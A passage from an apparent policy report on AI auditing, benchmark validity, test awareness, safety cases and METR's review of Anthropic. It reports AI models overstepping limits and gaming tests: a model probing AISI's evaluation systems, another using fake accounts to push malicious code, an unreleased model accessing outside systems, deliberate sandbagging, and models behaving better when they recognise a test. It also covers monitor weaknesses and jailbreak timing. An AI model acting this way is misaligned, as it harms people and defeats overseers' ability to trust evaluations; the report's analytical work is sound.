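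The White House Accord leaves AI companies to hire their own auditors. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then approve them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably benefit from formal qualifications that keep out less established competitors, but the objection is still reasonable. However, Desai's remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, would still let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

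Licensing auditors has the same limitation. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee verification organisations, but large developers would still choose which one to use. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which favours licensed private regulators, acknowledges that they might help their clients cheat on the government's goals, but argues that a government can watch five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies. This advantage is small for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers to watch.

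Illinois has the most detailed independence rules of any American state, but they resemble Gujarat's old system more than the one that worked.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Random assignment | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Developer |
| Fee | Whatever the two agree | Flat rate that covers the work | Whatever the two agree, if it does not depend on the findings |
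| Repeat checks of the auditor's work | Very few | 20% of readings | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None |

The Illinois bans on financial ties and on fees that depend on the findings should stop the crudest abuses. But a developer can hire a different auditor after a bad report, so an auditor who wants the contract again still has a reason to be lenient. The law also sets no limit on how many years in a row an auditor can serve, though even Gujarat's old system had one.

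Public scrutiny could make up for some of this, but the developer decides what to redact from the published report, for permitted reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Officials would struggle to repeat an auditor's work without the full report and the evidence behind it.

Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat design. Large developers will already have to file a yearly disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee, so the state could collect the cost of audits the same way and pay the auditors itself. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, while Illinois may have only three or four. Random assignment would still help, because an auditor could no longer win the next contract by writing a lenient report. The auditor might still hope for a job or other work from the developer, though.

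A new auditor would need time to learn how a developer builds and tests its models, and switching every year would waste much of that effort. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year. The state could then have a second auditor repeat part of the work. At Gujarat's 20% rate, that would mean repeating two out of ten audits a year.

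## How well do AI metrics measure safety?

No AI metric is yet reliable enough for a law to treat a good score as proof that a model is safe, but some are reliable enough for a bad score to serve as a warning. Taking over a simulated network shows that a model has that ability, while a failure may only mean that it had too few attempts. Many tests measure something other than what their names suggest, developers can game them, they become too easy as models improve, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An auditor could deal with much of the gaming but would still face the other problems.

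### Does the score match its name?

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or personality directly, so they ask whether a test's score is good evidence about the property the test is named after. They call this construct validity. AI researchers have the same difficulty when they measure whether a model is "safe" or "harmless".

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About 78% defined the property they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from easily available data. For example, a maths benchmark built from an exam that bans calculators contains numbers chosen for easy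 arithmetic, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle harder arithmetic.

These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out the unpublished tests that developers and governments use to check for dangerous capabilities.

A model can score well for the wrong reason without anyone cheating. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which staff of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 studies, describes a model that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. When images with drains were excluded, its performance fell by more than 20%.

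*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore make its model more capable and present the higher score as progress on safety.

Later evidence is more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in roughly the same order. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. A developer whose model did badly on one bias test could probably find another on which it did well.

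Some safety tests did track capability. One is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

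Benchmarks that used the same format, such as multiple choice or answers graded by another language model, also tended to produce similar rankings. In a regression that included both format and subject, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject.

Refusal tests did better in one respect, since tests of refusal and over-refusal evidently measure different things. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of test ranked models in opposite orders. China's standard is therefore right to set a pass mark for each.

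Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement need not mean the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several separate properties. Even so, lawmakers who require a minimum bias score have to name a test, and their choice may decide which models pass.

They also left out multi-step tests, so their results do not cover simulated cyberattacks. A link with general capability is not a flaw in those simulations, because they are meant to measure ability. But they may not resemble real attacks, which is why AISI was cautious about results from a network without defenders.

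### Risks that common benchmarks miss

A valid test is of little use to a regulator if it covers the wrong risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. On average, 62% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31% tested whether it performs reliably. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

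The six benchmarks were mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Specialised tests of dangerous capabilities exist, so the finding shows only that a developer cannot meet the EU's requirements by reporting the benchmarks it already uses for marketing.

Evaluators can learn more from existing questions by varying them, because refusing a dangerous request only in its original wording is weak evidence that a model is safe. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes an index that sorts safety benchmarks under the code's four risks. It then tests each model on the original questions, on reworded versions with the same intent, and in scenarios where the model acts as an agent.

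### Leaked questions and selected results

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes test questions, so a model may remember the answers. Eriksson and colleagues cite a check of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a coding competition website. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none added later. In a separate study of 30 models, only nine came with a report of how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

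Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers also keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so over time their models come to suit the benchmark even without seeing its questions.

Memorisation can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. If a model has memorised the answers to a hacking test, its score overstates the danger, and the developer has good reason to point this out, as OpenAI did with Astra. Developers have less reason to investigate when a model has memorised which requests a safety test expects it to refuse, because the score then overstates the model's safety.

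A developer that wants to avoid regulation may prefer its model to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2024 one team prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing as well as before on harmless ones. The team also trained models to hit particular scores. A dishonest developer could use the same methods, though this work doesn't show that any has.

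The best-documented case of gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes measure what users like, not safety, but companies care a great deal about their rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

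To measure the advantage this practice gives, the team entered one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the gap was due to chance. But a company that can keep its best result benefits from chance. If it entered 27 identical copies with independent errors of that size, the top one would on average score about 21 points too high. Real versions differ, which adds to the advantage. The team also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

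Training on data from the leaderboard helped even more. Singh and colleagues trained models on the same total amount of data but varied the share from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment. They disclose this, and the experiments don't depend on their motives. They mainly recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private entries. A regulator could require the same for safety tests, and the earlier calculation with five tests shows how much full reporting can achieve.

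Models sometimes cheat without encouragement from the developer. In one cyber test, AISI made a configuration error that made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to catch such attempts, but treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it can miss some.

### How quickly scores go out of date

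The Remote Labor Index shows how fast a score can rise. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3%.

The index measures capability and was never meant as a safety test. An authority could still have used it in October 2025 to decide which models needed extra scrutiny, with a threshold of 10%, four times the best score at the time. Thirteen months later, at least three models were above that threshold, since Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The threshold would still identify powerful models, but it would treat one that scored 21% the same as one that scored 41%.

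When models score near the top of a test's scale, the test no longer distinguishes between them, a problem researchers call saturation. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a given score becomes less informative as a test ages, so a regulator that relies on the score also has to keep checking the test.

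Tests of dangerous capabilities also become outdated. Models beat AISI's hardest cyber range within months. In biology and chemistry, testers often compare models with human experts. But by December 2025, AISI had found that the best models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Once models are well beyond expert level, the comparison can't show how much the danger is still growing, or whether a novice with the model's help could make a weapon.

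The consequences of saturation depend on what the test is for. If every new model passes a test of hacking ability, every developer has to take the precautions attached to it, which may be expensive but is cautious. But a test of safeguards no longer protects anyone once every new model passes it.

Some metrics avoid the problem because they have no maximum. AISI's experts record how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A refusal rate already near 100% could not have shown such a change. However, the experts still got past every tested system's safeguards. The result also depends on who is attacking, since someone who discovers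 a new trick could bring the time back down to minutes.

### Models that recognise a test

The newest problem, and the hardest to fix, is that a model may realize it could be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as people intend.

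A behavioural test is a sample. Testers watch what a model does in some situations and infer what it will do in others, which works only if the model behaves similarly in both. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and in 20% of those it takes for real. It correctly identifies 96% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. The cheating rates are then:

- in testing, 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = about 1.8%
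- in real use, 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% = about 18%.

These numbers are invented, apart from the 96%. Running the test a thousand more times would only estimate the 1.8% figure more precisely. Whether a regulator, an auditor or the developer chose the test also makes no difference. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently in tests than in real use, but engineers had to write the software that detected the laboratory. A model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

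A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it, and there is less evidence about behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes these figures but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the published results for the effect.

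A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its score. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if a law had set a maximum rate of 10%, Fable 5.2 would have passed only with the added line.

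Test awareness also makes improvement hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test can score as well as one that has been trained better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models realised they were in a test.

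Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The team therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

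Capability tests are less affected by models recognising that they are being tested. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so a high score on a hacking test is still evidence that it can hack. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that recognised the test could have underperformed on purpose.

Developers can also monitor what models do in real use, often by having a second model read the first one's actions and written reasoning. This avoids the artificial setting but finds problems only after people have started using the model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

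### What better testing can fix

Bean and colleagues recommend addressing contamination by keeping some test questions secret and checking whether models have already seen the rest. Testers can also generate new tasks by computer, so that no two runs are identical.

A secret test may not stay secret after its first use. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer receives the questions. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena collect every prompt visitors send to those models. An authority would need a steady supply of new questions or a way to run the model on computers whose data the developer cannot read.

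Keeping test questions secret also requires trusting whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private organisations hiding some or all of an evaluation. One of its examples is Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions, too.

Expert-built tasks improve validity, because a security specialist can design something closer to a real attack than a multiple-choice question. They are also expensive, so there are few of them, and small tests give imprecise results. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Measuring a rate of 30% to within five percentage points would take about 320 attempts.

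A law with a numerical pass mark therefore has to state how certain the result must be. Suppose it required a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its model takes over the network less than 30% of the time. Ten attempts would be enough only if the model failed in all ten. With one success, the true rate could be as high as 39%. If the law applied the 30% limit only to the observed rate, a model with two successes out of ten would pass.

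Few benchmarks meet even basic statistical standards. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which only four of 24 prominent language model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to replicate the results. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to report the number of attempts, the margin of error and the exact test conditions. But better reporting can't correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing or a model that behaves differently in tests.

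### What would remain under an audit

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't rely mainly on benchmarks for assurance that AI is safe. They think standard ways of judging whether a benchmark can be trusted are needed more than standard benchmarks. This is close to asking for someone to audit whether the tests are adequate.

Such an audit would help most against gaming. Unlike a regulator who receives only a final score, an auditor with full access could see every run, including those the developer would rather not publish, and search the training data for test questions.

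Validity would remain a problem under audited judgment. An auditor can reject BBQ as a measure of bias but may have no better test to replace it. Two competent auditors could prefer different tests and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Tests would also still go out of date. An auditor can reject an outdated test without waiting for a change in the law, whereas OFHEO's mortgage model badly needed such a change. But someone still has to build a harder test, and models may soon become too capable for that one too.

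Test awareness would affect the auditor's tests as much as the developer's. An auditor could ask for paired runs like peralice's, with and without signs that the task is a test, and compare the results with records of real use. If the model behaves worse without those signs, the ordinary test results overstate its safety. If it behaves the same, it may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

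## How well can outsiders judge a developer's own case for safety?

Outsiders can find serious faults in a developer's case for safety if they see the evidence behind it, but the public has to take much of the outsiders' verdict on trust. In 2026, for example, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It is also unclear whether two competent auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, although inspectors of Australian nursing homes agreed closely when they applied broad standards.

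### What an adequacy audit examines

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An adequacy audit tests each step of the argument. For a model's cyber abilities, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Developer's claim | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The main danger is an attack on a company network | What about power grids, or the suppliers of widely used software? |
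| Choice of tests | A model that can't take over our simulated network can't take over a real one | Is there an easier route that the simulation leaves out? |
| Elicitation | We drew out the model's full abilities | How many attempts and tokens did it get, and were its safeguards off? |
| Threshold | The risk is acceptable below 30% takeovers | Why 30%, and what could a criminal do with a model that scores 29%? |
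| Conclusion | The model is safe to release | Did you test the version you are releasing, and do its safeguards work? |

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that the law should make developers state the assumptions behind their safety claims. Three of these assumptions apply to tests of an existing model: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at causing the real harm, and the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. Developers would publish their assumptions and justifications where this is safe, and outside experts would review them. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop.

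These assumptions are easier to justify for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, evaluators need to understand the threats as well as the attackers do, and they can give themselves advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. But a model acting alone might find a way to cause harm that no human has thought of, or deliberately underperform on the test.

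Predicting whether the next model will be dangerous requires seven more assumptions. Developers usually watch for a precursor, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a hidden back door. The auditor has to ask whether the dangerous ability depends on the precursor, and whether the precursor appears early enough for testers to notice it first. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify either assumption rigorously.

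A safety case that needs many assumptions is fragile. If seven independent assumptions each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be 48%. To be 95% confident in all seven, an auditor would need to be about 99.3% confident in each.

Applied strictly, the proposal might stop frontier development now, since Barnett and Thiergart believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours such a halt. A regulator that does not favour one would have to say how much doubt about the assumptions it will accept. An auditor can estimate that doubt but has no special authority to decide how much is tolerable. Even without a halt, critics could use a published list of assumptions to decide what to examine.

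### METR's earlier reviews

METR first reviewed Anthropic's arguments in a pilot, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its later review of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an adequacy audit can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model.

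METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

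A compliance auditor would have had little reason to raise most of these points, and a passing score on a capability test would not have revealed them. The review also shows that a developer can reach the right conclusion for poor reasons. This matters because Anthropic might use the same kind of survey for a more capable model, and its conclusion could then be wrong.

Reviewers have had very different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may choose softer words from the start.

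METR has also tested safeguards by attacking them. Its *Updates* describe two three-week exercises on the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which found new vulnerabilities. A successful attack is stronger evidence than an opinion about a document, because it refutes a claim that the safeguard works. A failed attack proves less, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

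### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most ambitious review, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop dangerous ones before anyone has prepared for them. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training, computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

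Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
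| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the result.

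Access seems to have made a real difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Adding recent internal models to the data also raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Readers can't check much of METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up its competitors. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

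That reason is plausible, and for this topic it could even be a safety reason, because helping competitors go faster might increase the danger. But nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether each redaction was necessary. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. A government agency with access to the full version could check the redactions without publishing the secrets.

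Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, so it avoided the usual problem with auditors' fees. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could put future access at risk. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

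The access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR said readers would have learned more from "roughly two".

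An auditor looking only for false statements might have let the sentence pass, because 1.97 is less than two, but METR judged that the sentence understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

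The team spent about six person-months examining one question at one company. The European Central Bank's review of banks' models used about 100 people. Maurice Chiodo, who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Without one, Chiodo told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, nobody can audit that role.

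### Developers who interpret their own thresholds

When a threshold is defined in words, the developer decides when its model has crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the wording Anthropic has used since July 2026. The company meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI.

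In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

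METR compared recent progress with the average over an earlier period, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 10% above METR's average, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. It also matters whether the doubling has to come from AI alone. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. An auditor can point out these choices, but the policy's wording does not settle all of them.

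The word "expect" makes the threshold more cautious, because the company can act before the evidence is complete. It also makes the company's claims harder to audit. Outsiders can check a benchmark trend, but to check an expectation they need the company's internal forecasts, which Anthropic redacted, among other things.

Developers can also change the standards they set for themselves. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In November, a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, organised by the Center for AI Safety, attracted more than 1,000 signatures. The organisers cited this decision among their reasons.

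Anthropic's argument may be right, since pausing alone might achieve little. But a promise meant to restrain a company under competitive pressure is weaker if the company can withdraw it because of that pressure. A compliance auditor who checked Anthropic against its new policy would find no broken promise. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also updated two capability thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

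Revisions can also make a policy stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules and tightened controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems. Auditors should therefore compare each version of a framework with the previous one and check whether the latest model would have passed under the old wording.

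### Can employees talk to the auditor?

Documents alone are not enough for an audit. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because someone has to explain what a million files mean. At Anthropic, METR relied on interviews to interpret the data. But auditors who spend months among employees may come to see them as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called embedding auditors in a company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

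Employees also need to know what they may say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

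The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, especially of information that could help someone steal a model. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now tell an auditor less because they can't be sure where the line is. A written agreement could set out in advance what staff may disclose to the auditor and let them speak without a manager present. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients.

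### Safety cases as paperwork

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI's abilities are harder to predict than the behaviour of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

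OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides risk management into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment. The company tests the model's alignment before employees use it, then monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage.

Outsiders could easily check some of the claims in a developer's safety case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could give the order without warning and time the result. A claim that the model has no harmful aims is much harder to test. A good safety case would separate the two kinds of claim, so that strong evidence for one doesn't make the other look stronger.

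A safety case can miss a fatal danger, as one did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The safety case that BAE Systems had recently prepared for the Nimrod fleet should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly reading BAE's reports.

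Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the aircraft write them, and calling them "risk cases" to remind everyone to look for danger. Independent review was part of what failed, so hiring an outsider is no protection if that person only checks that the document exists. QinetiQ should have done the kind of checking METR did when it recalculated Anthropic's survey and research figures.

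AI safety cases can have similar gaps. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) for eleven months. It then revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. An auditor might have found the gap by testing the classifier during those months, but would probably have missed it by reading only the company's argument.

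### Would two auditors agree?

If verdicts depend heavily on who does the audit, developers will look for a lenient auditor and courts will struggle to rely on the results. There is little direct evidence on how much verdicts about AI depend on the auditor. The closest comes from groups that use public documents to score developers' safety practices. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published grades from a panel of experts, and the nonprofit SaferAI published ratings of companies' risk management.

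| Developer | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither thought any company did well. They disagreed about whether Google DeepMind or Meta came third. This is only a rough test of agreement, because the institute graded companies' conduct more broadly and its overall grades don't show how far the individual experts differed.

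*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. These scores show what the frameworks leave out, but they don't measure how well companies follow them.

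Research on nursing homes suggests that a list of 65 criteria may not produce more consistent verdicts than a few broad questions, even though it looks more objective. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared inspections in the United States, which had more than 500 mostly specific federal standards, with inspections in Australia, which had 31 broad ones on matters such as residents' privacy and a homelike environment.

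The researchers observed inspections in both countries. To measure consistency in Australia, they had an independent rater assess 50 homes alongside the official teams, and the two sets of overall scores had a correlation above 0.9. American ratings were less consistent, even though the American standards were written to leave less to judgment.

The number of standards helps explain this result. Suppose inspectors have time to check only 100 of 500 rules, and each picks them at random. If one inspector finds a violation, a second has a one in five chance of checking the same rule. With 31 standards, both can consider every one. The Australian inspectors also discussed the evidence with each other, the staff and the residents before settling on a rating, which helped them form a shared view of what the standards meant.

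The comparison is limited because the American evidence did not come from a matching experiment and the two countries' inspectors worked under different legal systems. But the accounting experiment in which executives agreed more under a less precise standard supports the same conclusion.

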